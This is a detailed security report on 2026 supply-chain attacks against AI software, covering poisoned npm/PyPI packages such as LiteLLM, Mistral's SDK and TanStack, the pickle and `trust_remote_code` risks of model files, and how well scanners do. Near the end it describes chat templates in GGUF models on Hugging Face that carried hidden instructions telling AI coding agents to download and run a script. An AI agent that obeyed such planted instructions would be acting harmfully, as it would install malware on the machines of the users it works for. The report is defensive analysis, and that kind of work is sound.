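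In an early analysis, *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026), the supply-chain security company SafeDep instead inferred that the attackers had stolen npm tokens and had write access to TanStack's repository. Its evidence of write access was that the poisoned packages fetched their malware from a commit at the repository's own GitHub address. But an attacker doesn't need write access for that. GitHub stores a repository together with its forks, the copies that other people make, and a stranger's commit in a fork can be fetched through the original's address.

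### How the malware spread

Security companies named the campaign Mini Shai-Hulud, after a worm that spread through npm in September 2025. A worm is malware that copies itself from victim to victim. A package worm automatically steals credentials, finds the packages each one can be used to publish, and publishes new versions of them that contain a copy of itself.

SafeDep found that the 11 May malware searched for npm publishing tokens, GitHub tokens and the identity tokens of GitHub Actions jobs. Because it searched for identity tokens, it also put projects without a stored token at risk if it ran in a job that was allowed to publish.

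The pattern of releases also suggests that a program was working through lists. The attackers published 401 versions within five hours, often covering every package under one publisher's name. UiPath, which makes automation software, had one malicious version in each of 65 packages. A publisher called squawk had five malicious versions in each of 20 packages.

The malware could also spread without a registry. Like the Tensorlake malware, it planted settings files for Claude Code and VS Code in the victim's repositories. It used stolen GitHub tokens to commit these files and a full copy of itself to branches, so it could reach other developers who opened those branches.

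### Mistral AI and Guardrails AI

The few AI packages the campaign hit were the official JavaScript and Python SDKs of Mistral AI, a French model developer, and Guardrails AI, a framework for checking model outputs.

On npm, the attackers published three malicious versions of each of Mistral's three packages. SafeDep analyzed one of them, version 2.2.2 of the main SDK, and found that the malware would have failed to launch during installation. The launch command looked for a file called `tanstack_runner.js`, a name left over from the TanStack packages, but the file in Mistral's package had a different name. Users of that version probably escaped the malware, but the other versions would need to be examined before concluding the same about them.

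The two Python packages, `mistralai` 2.4.6 and `guardrails-ai` 0.10.1, were built differently. SafeDep recovered a copy of the Guardrails package and found 15 extra lines in the file that Python reads when a program imports it. On Linux, those lines downloaded and ran a second program. They ran only on import, so a scanner that only installed the package in a sandbox would have missed the attack. PyPI had withdrawn Mistral's package before SafeDep could get a copy, but LiteLLM, which checked whether it was affected, also describes malware that ran on import. LiteLLM's gateway was safe because it sends requests directly to Mistral's API and has never depended on Mistral's SDK.

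Neither Python release came from its project's release workflow. Mistral's source repository had no version 2.4.6 and no commits on 11 May. How the attackers got permission to publish on PyPI is unknown. The npm malware did not look for PyPI credentials in their usual file, so SafeDep suggests the credentials came from environment variables on infected build machines or from another source. The server that supplied the second program displayed a taunting message signed "TeamPCP", the name of the group behind the Trivy attack, though anyone could have used that name.

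### Counting the packages

Accounts of the campaign give totals of 42, 84, more than 170, 401 and 404, which are mostly counts of different things. The figures of 42 and 84 cover TanStack alone. The whole campaign hit about 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, and 401 and 404 are counts of versions. SafeDep's figures break down as follows.

| Publisher or package | Packages | Malicious versions |
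|---|---|---|
| UiPath | 65 | 65 |
| TanStack | 42 | 84 |
| squawk | 20 | 100 |
| tallyui | 10 | 30 |
| Mistral AI (npm) | 3 | 9 |
| OpenSearch client | 1 | 4 |
| beproduct's `nestjs-auth` | 1 | 18 |
| Mistral AI and Guardrails AI (PyPI) | 2 | 2 |
| Others, by subtraction | about 28 | about 92 |
| Total | about 172 | 404 |

The 401 versions are those SafeDep counted in the five-hour burst on npm. Adding the two on PyPI gives 403, which leaves one version unexplained. The number of packages better measures how many projects the attackers reached, since a single package accounted for 18 versions. Even the package count overstates the number of separate break-ins, because one credential could give access to all of a publisher's packages.

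### LiteLLM's controls after March

LiteLLM had more reason than most projects to protect its releases. After the March attack, its developers rebuilt the pipeline. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, lists most of the changes, and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German news report, describes the last one below:

- Security scans and unit tests ran in isolated environments.
- Releases moved to a separate repository, which made the release credentials harder to reach from the tests.
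- Trusted publishing replaced the long-lived PyPI token.
- Docker tags for releases became immutable, so nobody could replace an image that was already out.
- The pipeline signed its Docker images. LiteLLM used one stored key for all of them, starting with version 1.83.0-nightly.
- Only an account tied to one particular laptop in the company's office could publish.

LiteLLM was still planning to add SLSA provenance in April. The changes it had already made addressed the weaknesses that let the March attackers in, so a poisoned scanner would no longer have found a publishing token to steal. But all of these controls ran on GitHub or depended on settings there, which an owner of the company's GitHub organisation could change.

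### From a leaked key to version 1.107.0

In its root-cause analysis of 23 October, LiteLLM (2026) traces the second attack to a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository with the master key to an internal deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and identified the keys they needed to revoke, but they never revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit doesn't remove copies that others have already made, and the key remained usable for another 136 days.

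On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform. The agents there needed a GitHub token to propose code changes. It should have belonged to a service account with narrow permissions, but it belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full rights. GitHub usually asks owners to confirm their identity again before a sensitive action, but it doesn't for tokens of this type, which it issues after the two-factor check.

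That evening the attacker ran workflows in two of LiteLLM's repositories to extract their secrets, and deleted the records minutes later, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The secrets included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. With three identities, the attacker could propose a change from one account and approve it from another.

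The release came 11 days later. The attacker wanted the release repository to take its source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real BerriAI/litellm. The attacker first tried to get this change through normal review, but the repository restricted who could approve it. So the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change. This happened between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on 21 October.

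A release also needed approval. Ordinarily this had to come from the account on the office laptop, but earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that it could ship bug fixes more often. Any engineer could then approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM concedes that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax or remove the rule anyway, so the earlier change mainly saved the attacker from leaving another conspicuous entry in the audit log.

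The pipeline then ran as normal on the wrong code. It built version 1.107.0, published it to PyPI at about 11:40 UTC and released signed Docker images at 11:46. Immutable tags did not prevent this, because the release was a new version with a new tag, and general tags such as `latest` are supposed to move to each new release. By 11:54 the attacker had deleted the records of the release runs.

Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM became aware of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, after it had been exposed for about 1 hour 43 minutes. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads.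 The malware stole credentials whenever Python started, and within hours the attacker was testing the stolen cloud keys.

Some early news reports describe a different route, in which the attacker found the tokens in the logs of an internal gateway. These reports relied on LiteLLM's own status updates, parts of which the company has since marked as inaccurate or incomplete. In its first updates, the company also claimed that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The later analysis undermines that claim. The controls were not independent, because an owner's token could override both the branch protection and the approval rule.

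### Are attestations useless?

The events of May and October make a fairly strong case against provenance. Official pipelines produced the malware in the TanStack, LiteLLM, keyv and Tensorlake attacks. An attestation from such a pipeline is accurate even though the file is malicious. It could even do harm if a team checks attested packages less carefully than others. Also, pip doesn't verify attestations by default.

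Trusted publishing, which the registries' attestations usually rely on, removes the stored token. The attackers in March needed only that token, while the attacker in October had to take over an owner's account, rewrite the release workflow and run the release inside LiteLLM's own systems. This is an improvement, but its size depends on how well the project has configured its pipeline. TanStack had no stored npm token either, and a pull request from a stranger was still enough to compromise it.

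Attestations also let outsiders see when the recorded origin of a file is wrong. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build records for LiteLLM's container image listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm. A program comparing the two names would catch the extra hyphen, which a person could easily overlook. The build records remained in the published image after the attacker deleted the workflow records.

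Another clue was that the PyPI package for version 1.107.0 contained three files that were not in the official source. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company, found them by comparing the two, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026). This comparison needs no attestation, but it takes more work than checking a name.

The table shows what users could have learned from provenance in the attacks described so far. It assumes that each project normally attached attestations and that its users required them, which was often not the case.

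| Malicious release | Did the official pipeline publish it? | What a check of provenance would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 (March) | No | No attestation from the official pipeline |
| Mistral AI 2.4.6 and Guardrails AI 0.10.1 on PyPI (May) | No | No attestation from the official pipeline |
| TanStack (May) | Yes, with malware running in the release job | Nothing wrong |
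| Tensorlake SDK 0.5.144 (October) | Yes, from malicious code in the official source | Nothing wrong |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 (October) | Yes, from a lookalike repository | The wrong source repository |

Provenance is still useful because it would have exposed direct uploads and the lookalike repository, though not an attack from inside the official build or source. LiteLLM's attacker could have avoided the mismatch by using the owner's token to commit the malware to BerriAI/litellm, but it would then have been in a public repository that maintainers and scanners watch. Provenance leaves attackers fewer places to hide malware, but somebody still has to check those places. At Tensorlake, nobody caught the malicious files before the release.

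### What LiteLLM changed after October

LiteLLM first removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker had not touched. It then began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had reached. In a later post, *What we are changing after October 21*, LiteLLM accepts that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, and tries to explain why the work done after March had not prevented it.

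On 27 October LiteLLM (2026) also announced a private registry, through which organisations will get fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before the public does. The company reasons that attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into a working attack. The registry addresses unintentional mistakes in the gateway's code and has little to do with poisoned releases.

LiteLLM replaced its stored image-signing key on 23 October and published the new key's fingerprint a week later. In November, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3, it switched to keyless signing, so there is no longer a stored key for an intruder to steal.

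Keyless signing alone would not have exposed the October release. In the verification instructions for the 4 December release, reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), users check that the signature came from the release workflow on the main branch of BerriAI/project-releaser. In October the attacker altered the release repository without renaming it. If the altered workflow ran on the main branch, as the overridden branch protection suggests, its signature would have passed the same check. To catch a repeat of that attack, users would also have to check which repository supplied the source code.

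## How the dependencies of AI software differ

Attackers could use most of the techniques described so far, including stolen tokens, poisoned caches and startup files, against any Python or JavaScript package. But security writers often argue that AI software is unusually exposed because of what its packages can reach, how they arrive and how people install them. Two of their usual reasons are fairly particular to AI. Gateways gather many keys in one place, and GPU libraries often come from an extra package index. Most of the other reasons also apply to ordinary software.

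### The dependency networks

*PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) provides a baseline for Python packages in general. It resolved the dependencies of 378,573 packages on PyPI and found that a package had, on average, 2.6 direct dependencies and a dependency tree 2.3 levels deep.

In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) mapped the packages people use to build with large language models (LLMs). They collected 54,393 candidates from PyPI and npm by keyword, had a language model sort them, reviewed the uncertain ones by hand and kept 13,486. They then checked a sample of 270 and found that about 95% were correctly included.

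A quarter of these packages have no dependency link to any other package in the set, and about 85% depend on at most one other. But a few are very widely used. OpenAI's SDK had 1,891 direct dependents, or about 2,485 including indirect ones. Pandas, a general data-analysis library, was second with 1,864, and Hugging Face's transformers library was third with 1,043.

Model developers' own code follows a similar pattern. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the repositories of 52 open-source LLMs and found 482 packages, including Python's built-in ones. About 60% appeared in only one repository, while PyTorch appeared in more than 40. *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in data from 2021, with a small number of packages bringing most of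 the others into the networks around TensorFlow and PyTorch.

The dependencies of ordinary Python software are just as concentrated, but on a far larger scale. Mahon and colleagues found 100,213 packages whose dependencies allowed a vulnerable version of urllib3, a library for making web requests. An attacker who poisoned urllib3 could therefore reach about 40 times as many packages as one who poisoned OpenAI's SDK.

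In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects covering a whole AI system, from data collection to serving a model. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. Dependencies add nearly four lines of code for each line in the projects themselves. However, 51 million of the projects' own 82.6 million lines belong to infrastructure that ordinary cloud applications also use, such as software for running containers and collecting logs. The total therefore mostly reflects the size of modern cloud systems.

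### Keys to many services in one place

A gateway like LiteLLM, which needs every provider's key, can keep them in a database, so malware can search there as well as in environment variables and local files. Help Net Security reports that the October malware tried to extract stored credentials and model settings from such databases. The researchers who analysed it cautioned that the code shows what the attackers wanted but doesn't prove they succeeded against any particular deployment.

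Gateways can also collect secrets that nobody meant to give them. LiteLLM observed cases where Claude Code put a user's GitHub token in a response body, so a gateway that logged full responses would have stored the token.

It is hard to say how common this concentration is. Hu and colleagues sorted their packages into 14 functions, and "LLM gateway" was the largest group, with 3,165 packages or 23% of the total. But they used the label for any package that mediates between an application and a model, so many are probably small wrappers that need only one key.

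Ordinary software also has places where credentials are concentrated, such as build pipelines and dedicated password servers. LiteLLM is unusual because one package serves both as the gateway that holds an organisation's keys and as a small library for calling models. Developers install it casually or get it automatically as a dependency of another package, which rarely happens with a password server.

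### Packages that arrive unrequested

LiteLLM reached Callum McMahon's laptop that way in March, fetched by a plugin that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Developers of such plugins and of agent frameworks use libraries like LiteLLM to support many model providers without writing the connections themselves. FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency. It did not count packages that depend on those, so the full number is higher.

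Agent frameworks also use one another. *ADK Arena* (2026), a study of kits for building agents, found that 14 frameworks use LangChain and 10 use LlamaIndex. The 14 that use LangChain are nearly half of the frameworks with any links to other frameworks. It also found that 74% of the links between frameworks are undeclared, meaning one framework's code imports another without listing it as a dependency.

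Undeclared links make the network harder to map, but they also limit how far a poisoned release would spread. pip installs only what a package declares. Of the 14 frameworks that use LangChain, only five have it as a hard dependency, so a malicious LangChain release would not automatically reach everyone who installed the other nine. People who already have LangChain alongside one of those nine would still be at risk, because the framework could import LangChain and trigger malware that runs on import. A tool that reads only declared dependencies would not have warned them.

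Transitive dependencies are normal throughout Python. In the PyPI-wide data, dependencies that allowed a version with a known vulnerability were 6.2 levels down on average. The newer problem is software that installs packages while a developer is doing something else, such as editor plugins, or coding assistants when they choose packages themselves.

### A dependency avoided

LiteLLM's developers avoid depending on the providers' SDKs where they can send the requests themselves. Dholakia and Jaffer explain that the poisoned Mistral SDK did not affect the gateway in May because it calls Mistral's API over plain HTTP, using the general web client httpx. If the gateway had loaded that SDK, the malware would have run on a machine that also held the keys for other providers.

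When LiteLLM calls a provider without using its SDK, LiteLLM's developers have to write the code that builds each request and reads each answer, and update it when the provider changes its API. They still depend on httpx and the packages beneath it, but one web client can serve every provider, whereas each SDK would add another publisher to trust.

The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that after the March attack, Jim Fan, a director of AI at Nvidia, recommended lean, custom code over sprawling dependency chains. This advice is reasonable for an application that sends simple requests to one model, but much less practical for a training library, because few teams could write and maintain their own replacement for PyTorch.

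### Frequent releases and loose version ranges

After the March attack, FutureSearch measured how many packages would have accepted a malicious release by checking the version range that each of the 2,337 packages declared for LiteLLM.

| Declared range for LiteLLM | Packages | Allowed the malicious versions? |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| Upper limit that still included 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
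| Upper limit below those versions | 74 | No |
| Pinned to a safe version | 209 | No |

In total, 88% allowed the malicious versions. The share of users who installed them could be lower, because a lockfile from before the attack would have kept an application on a safe version whatever its dependencies declared. The download records fit this explanation. Safe versions went disproportionately to users of uv, a newer installer that many people use with lockfiles, while pip accounted for most downloads of the malicious ones.

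Two studies of vulnerable dependencies can't be used to tell whether LLM developers use looser version ranges than other Python developers, because they examined different kinds of software and checked for different numbers of vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues checked LLM repositories against 890 known vulnerabilities and found that 25 of the 33 with dependency files, or 76%, allowed or required at least one vulnerable version. Mahon and colleagues checked published Python packages against only 67 and found that about 37% of all the packages they resolved allowed a vulnerable version.

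In the LLM repositories, 19.8% of pins (exact version requirements) kept the dependency at a version with a known flaw, while 28.5% of looser ranges included such a version. JavaScript developers nonetheless began to pin more of their dependencies around 2020, after years of favouring ranges, according to *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), a study of npm packages and GitHub projects.

The best-known AI packages clearly release new versions often. Between the two attacks on LiteLLM, from 24 March to 21 October, its version number went from 1.82 to 1.107, or one minor version roughly every eight days. It is less clear whether AI packages as a whole release unusually often. Hu and colleagues recorded 123,992 versions of 10,354 LLM packages on PyPI, or about 12 each. PyPI overall had more than 6 million releases of 627,810 projects in 2025, or about 10 each. LLM packages are mostly younger, so they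 probably do release faster, but the averages don't suggest a large difference.

Frequent releases help an attacker because another new version looks routine, and because reviewers have little time to examine one release before the next replaces it.

### Large compiled files

AI libraries do much of their numerical work in compiled code, which has been translated from a language such as C++ into instructions for a processor. A reviewer can read a Python file directly, but has to reverse-engineer a compiled file or rebuild it from source and compare the results. GPU libraries often come in several builds for different hardware. The October LiteLLM release contained compiled malware and reached PyPI in seven builds for macOS, Linux and Windows.

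There is little evidence that this has made AI packages easier to poison. The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM in March, and later PyTorch Lightning and Mistral's Python SDK, launched their malware from readable Python code. The attacks still worked because users installed the packages before anyone had read that code.

Cesarano and Monperrus listed the direct dependencies of C and C++ projects but did not try to resolve the transitive ones. Their graph also omits GPU drivers, which programs load only at runtime. The true network is therefore larger than 11,508 packages, by an unknown amount.

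Ordinary packages for cryptography, databases and image processing also contain compiled code. AI libraries stand out more for their size, which can be a reason to drop them. Gao and colleagues studied packages that had stopped depending on PyTorch and found that the most common reason was to simplify what the package did and make the installation smaller.

### Extra package indexes and torchtriton

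Large files are also why AI developers often install packages from more than one index. PyPI limits file sizes, and a library such as PyTorch needs different builds for different GPUs, so its developers offer some builds on their own index. Users of those builds install PyTorch from that index and nearly everything else from PyPI. If both indexes have a package with the same name, the installer has to select one, and an attacker can exploit this in a dependency confusion attack.

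In December 2022, an attacker impersonated a package that PyTorch's nightly builds depended on. These builds, the experimental versions that PyTorch releases daily, required `torchtriton`, which PyTorch published only on its own index. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package, even though they had typed the right name and used the official index.

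When a package is available from more than one index, pip usually installs the highest version, whichever index it comes from. Sarahan (2024) calls this "version priority" in *PEP 766*, a proposal for describing how Python installers work. PyTorch incorrectly stated in a notice on 31 December that PyPI takes precedence over other indexes.

The package contained a compiled program that collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, skipping large ones. It sent them out disguised as DNS queries, the lookups that computers make to find internet addresses. It ran only when a program imported `triton`, which PyTorch did not do by default, so many people who installed the package probably lost nothing. The uploader later said that they had meant no harm and had deleted the data (Wiz, 2022), but people whose SSH keys were taken could not safely rely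 on that claim.

PyTorch renamed its dependency to `pytorch-triton` and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that no one else could take the new name. This protected only one name, and a general solution has been much harder to agree on. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) proposed that indexes list the other indexes that may supply the same package, so that installers could refuse the rest. Python's packaging developers provisionally accepted the idea but rejected it three years later because nobody had met the conditions for final approval, which included a working implementation in PyPI.

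pip still combines indexes, but uv searches them in order. Astral, the company that makes uv, explains in its documentation that the tool stops at the first index containing a package and considers only the versions there. It cites torchtriton as an example of what this prevents. If a user lists PyTorch's index first, a stranger's package on PyPI can't displace one of the same name on PyTorch's.

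PyTorch's index also carries old copies of some common packages, including numpy. A project that needs a newer numpy fails to install, because uv finds numpy on PyTorch's index and doesn't check PyPI. *uv*, a personal guide to installing PyTorch with the tool, solves this by turning on the `unsafe-best-match` option, which makes uv compare versions across all the indexes, as pip does. PyTorch users therefore have a practical reason to turn off a protection that the attack on PyTorch helped to justify.

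Companies that keep private packages on an internal index face the same risk, whatever software they write. In AI, it also affects members of the public who want a library that works with their GPU.

### Notebooks and GPU clusters

Researchers often work in notebooks, documents that mix text with code and run the code in a single session. Many notebooks install their packages in the first few lines. On a hosted service, each new session may start with an empty environment, so those lines fetch the latest versions unless the author has pinned specific ones. Malware in one of the packages could then read any passwords or keys the author had loaded in the session.

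GPUs are expensive, so teams tend to share them. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of an operator who trains a model on a shared cluster, stores it in Amazon's cloud storage and serves it with vLLM, an inference server. A training job in such a system may need credentials for both the data and the finished model.

Attackers have prepared for systems that several teams share. FutureSearch found that if the March LiteLLM malware obtained a Kubernetes service account's token, it tried to read the secrets in all namespaces, which separate one team's applications from another's. The attempt would fail if the account was properly restricted from reading other teams' secrets. The October attacker tested Amazon credentials taken from build machines and Kubernetes nodes, and Wiz's researchers saw the attacker check whether the credentials gave access to AI models.

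These incidents show that shared clusters are worth attacking, but not that AI clusters are less secure than others. The many companies that run ordinary websites on Kubernetes can make the same permission mistakes. The argument about notebooks is even weaker, because it is based on how people commonly use them rather than on a known attack.

### Four kinds of package compared

A package's function affects where people run it and which secrets malware inside it is likely to find. The locations and secrets below are typical examples, not measurements.

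| Kind | Secrets within reach | Usual location | Who pulls it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin provider SDK, such as OpenAI's | One provider's key, plus whatever else the user's account can read | Laptops and application servers | Application developers, and 1,891 packages in the network that Hu and colleagues mapped |
| AI gateway, such as LiteLLM | Keys for every provider, the gateway's database and any logged requests | A server that the whole organisation uses, but also laptops when used as a library | Platform teams, and 2,337 packages that FutureSearch counted |
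| Training library, such as PyTorch | Credentials for training data, stored models and the cluster | Notebooks and GPU clusters | Researchers, and other machine-learning libraries |
| Inference server, such as vLLM | Model files, tokens for downloading models, and users' prompts | GPU servers, often behind a gateway | Infrastructure engineers, usually on purpose |

Model files appear in the table as something to steal, although some can also carry malicious code of their own.

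Where a library usually runs is only a guide to where a compromised version will do damage. PyTorch Lightning is a training library, but the best-documented damage from its poisoned version was on a local machine at Intercom.

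## Model files that can run code

Attackers can also hide malware in a model. Developers who build on open models usually download them from Hugging Face, a hub that hosts millions of them. A model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that can't run by themselves. But one of the most popular formats for storing weights can also store instructions, and some models come with scripts, so loading such a model can run a stranger's code.

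### How loading a pickle runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. An object can contain other objects, some of which Python can recreate only by calling particular functions. A pickle file therefore holds instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file.

Python loads a model from a pickle file by following the instructions in the file (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PickleBall*). Some instructions create simple values, such as numbers or text. Others look up a function by name in Python's libraries, or call that function with the values created so far and keep the result. When the instructions end, Python gives the program the last result, which is the loaded model.

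The function named in a harmless pickle file might turn stored data back into a table of weights. But pickle doesn't restrict which functions a file can name, so an attacker can choose one that passes a command to the operating system. The command then runs during loading, with the user's permissions, before the user has given the model any input. An attacker can add such a command to a working model without stopping it from loading. People have publicised the danger since 2011.

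### Weights, loading code and library

What people call "a model" usually needs three things to run, and each can expose the user in a different way.

| Part | Where it comes from | How it could run an attacker's code |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A file in the model's repository | The file format allows instructions, as pickle does |
| Loading code | Python files in the same repository | The user permits it, for example by setting `trust_remote_code` |
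| Library | PyPI or another registry | Attackers have poisoned the package, or it has a flaw in how it reads files |

Hugging Face's transformers library can build a standard model from a settings file, but a new design may need code that the library doesn't have yet. The developers then put that code in the model's repository, as DeepSeek did for its R1 model. transformers runs it only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true.

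This setting lets the repository's Python files do anything the user's own programs can do. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) read about 600 developer discussions for *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* and found that many people thought the setting only let the library load metadata.

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7%. They scanned this code using rules that detect known signs of malware, and 7% of these repositories matched at least one rule. But 83% of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format, and they found no clear evidence of malware. None of the five hubs they studied fully isolated custom code when a user loaded a model. Hugging Face gives some organisations a verified badge, which confirms their identity but not the safety of their code.

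### Safetensors and PyTorch's restricted mode

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file stores weight values and can't call functions. Kellas and colleagues report that the format has passed independent security audits. The loader also rejects a file whose declared weights don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a hidden program.

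Safetensors only prevents the weight files from running code. A repository can store its weights in this format and still require `trust_remote_code`, which runs the author's code when the user loads the model.

PyTorch's developers instead kept pickle but restricted what it can do. The `torch.load` function has a `weights_only` mode that allows a file to use only a short list of approved functions. The mode appeared in PyTorch 1.13, but users had to turn it on themselves until it became the default in version 2.6.

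The restricted mode also had a serious flaw. OSV's database entry *CVE-2025-32434*, published on 18 April 2025, describes how a malicious model could run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with `weights_only` turned on, and rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. Ji'an Zhou, who discovered it, points out in the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation had described this mode as safe. Careful users had therefore relied on a protection that didn't work. Version 2.6.0, which made the restricted mode the default, also fixed the flaw.

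Even in newer versions of PyTorch, the default restricted mode protects users only if the library they use leaves it on. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 of them, or 15%, contained a model that the restricted mode would refuse to load. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Flair, a library for analysing text, turns the restriction off so that its models will load. Someone who uses Flair with an up-to-date version of PyTorch may therefore load an unrestricted pickle without choosing to.

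### How common pickle still is

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at every Hugging Face repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained a pickle file. Together, these repositories had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month.

This figure overstates how often people load pickles. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the count doesn't show which file each user loaded. Repositories with only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

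### Test files and real attacks

Security companies have reported malicious models on Hugging Face for several years. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites reports from JFrog in 2024 and ReversingLabs in 2025, and a 2024 news story that put the number of malicious models there at over 100. It also describes two academic scans. MalHug found 91 malicious models among about 760,000, or roughly one in 8,400, and ModelTracer found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The scans used different methods and samples, so neither rate is a good estimate of the risk to a typical user.

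Some malicious files on Hugging Face are researchers' tests. Pradhan and colleagues uploaded malicious models, including one named "dont_download_this", to see whether the site's scanners would catch them. A scan can therefore find working malicious code that was not part of an attack.

Unlike these harmless tests, three campaigns from 2026 were real attacks, and in each, at least part of the malicious material was outside the model weights.

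| Campaign | Where the malicious material was | Would safetensors weights have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI model, May | A script that users had to run | No |
| Fake Llama model, 24 November | Loading code and pickle files | Only the part in the pickle files |
| "Uncensored" models, November | Chat templates and a program appended to the weights | Only the appended program |

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The attacker copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a credential stealer.

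The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, thinks this number was almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns. It is unknown how many people ran the script, but probably far fewer than 244,000 did.

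JFrog discovered the November campaign that used a fake Llama model. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the attacker put a credential stealer in both the loading code and two pickle files. PyTorch's restricted mode would have blocked the pickles, but not the loading code. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model, which had no weights and relied on loading code. Hugging Face displayed no warning about the second model, but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no evidence of victims.

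The third campaign used GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3.27 million public model repositories on the hub and finding five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The attackers had altered the models' chat templates. A chat template is a short script that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads, so it can add instructions that the user never sees.

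In two of the models, the attacker had also appended a Windows remote-control program after the weights, where GGUF loaders don't read. The program did nothing by itself. On 26 November the attacker changed the templates so that the models would begin each answer with a command that started the hidden program if a user copied and ran it. The other three models had templates containing instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

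The title of Düzgün's article refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the article counts 2,428 downloads and says the number of people could be lower. The number of infections could be lower still. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to the two models that contained the hidden program, and copies downloaded before 26 November lacked the template that triggered it. The other three models could do harm only through an agent that could run commands.

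The safetensors format would have ruled out the appended program but not the malicious templates, because safetensors models also have chat templates, usually in a separate file.

### How well scanners do

Pradhan and colleagues tested five tools on three sets of models: 85 malicious ones from the MalHug collection, 3,000 that they built to evade detection, and 3,000 ordinary ones from Hugging Face.

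| Tool | How it decides | Known malicious models caught (of 85) | Purpose-built models caught (of 3,000) | Ordinary models wrongly flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | List of forbidden functions | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | List of permitted functions | 85 | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | List of permitted functions | 85 | 2,039 | 54 |
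| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does | 63 | 2,681 | 0 |

PickleScan and ModelScan did almost perfectly on the known malicious models but caught none of the new ones. A scanner that looks for forbidden functions misses attacks that use functions not on its list, and Python has many of those. Fickling uses a stricter list of permitted functions, but it flagged 94% of ordinary models, so most users would soon ignore its warnings.

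PyTorch's restricted mode achieved a better balance, but it missed 961 of the 1,000 models in one of the three purpose-built groups. The purpose-built files show what a capable attacker could do, but not how often real malware gets through. "No threats found" is weak evidence that a file is safe when its author may have tested it against the same scanners.

Hugging Face's upload scanners had similar gaps. Pradhan and colleagues uploaded a handful of their models, and the hardest type to detect passed all five scanners. Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan marked the other two types as suspicious, but the remaining four scanners missed them. Scanners that check model files for malicious instructions can also miss malware in the repository's loading code.

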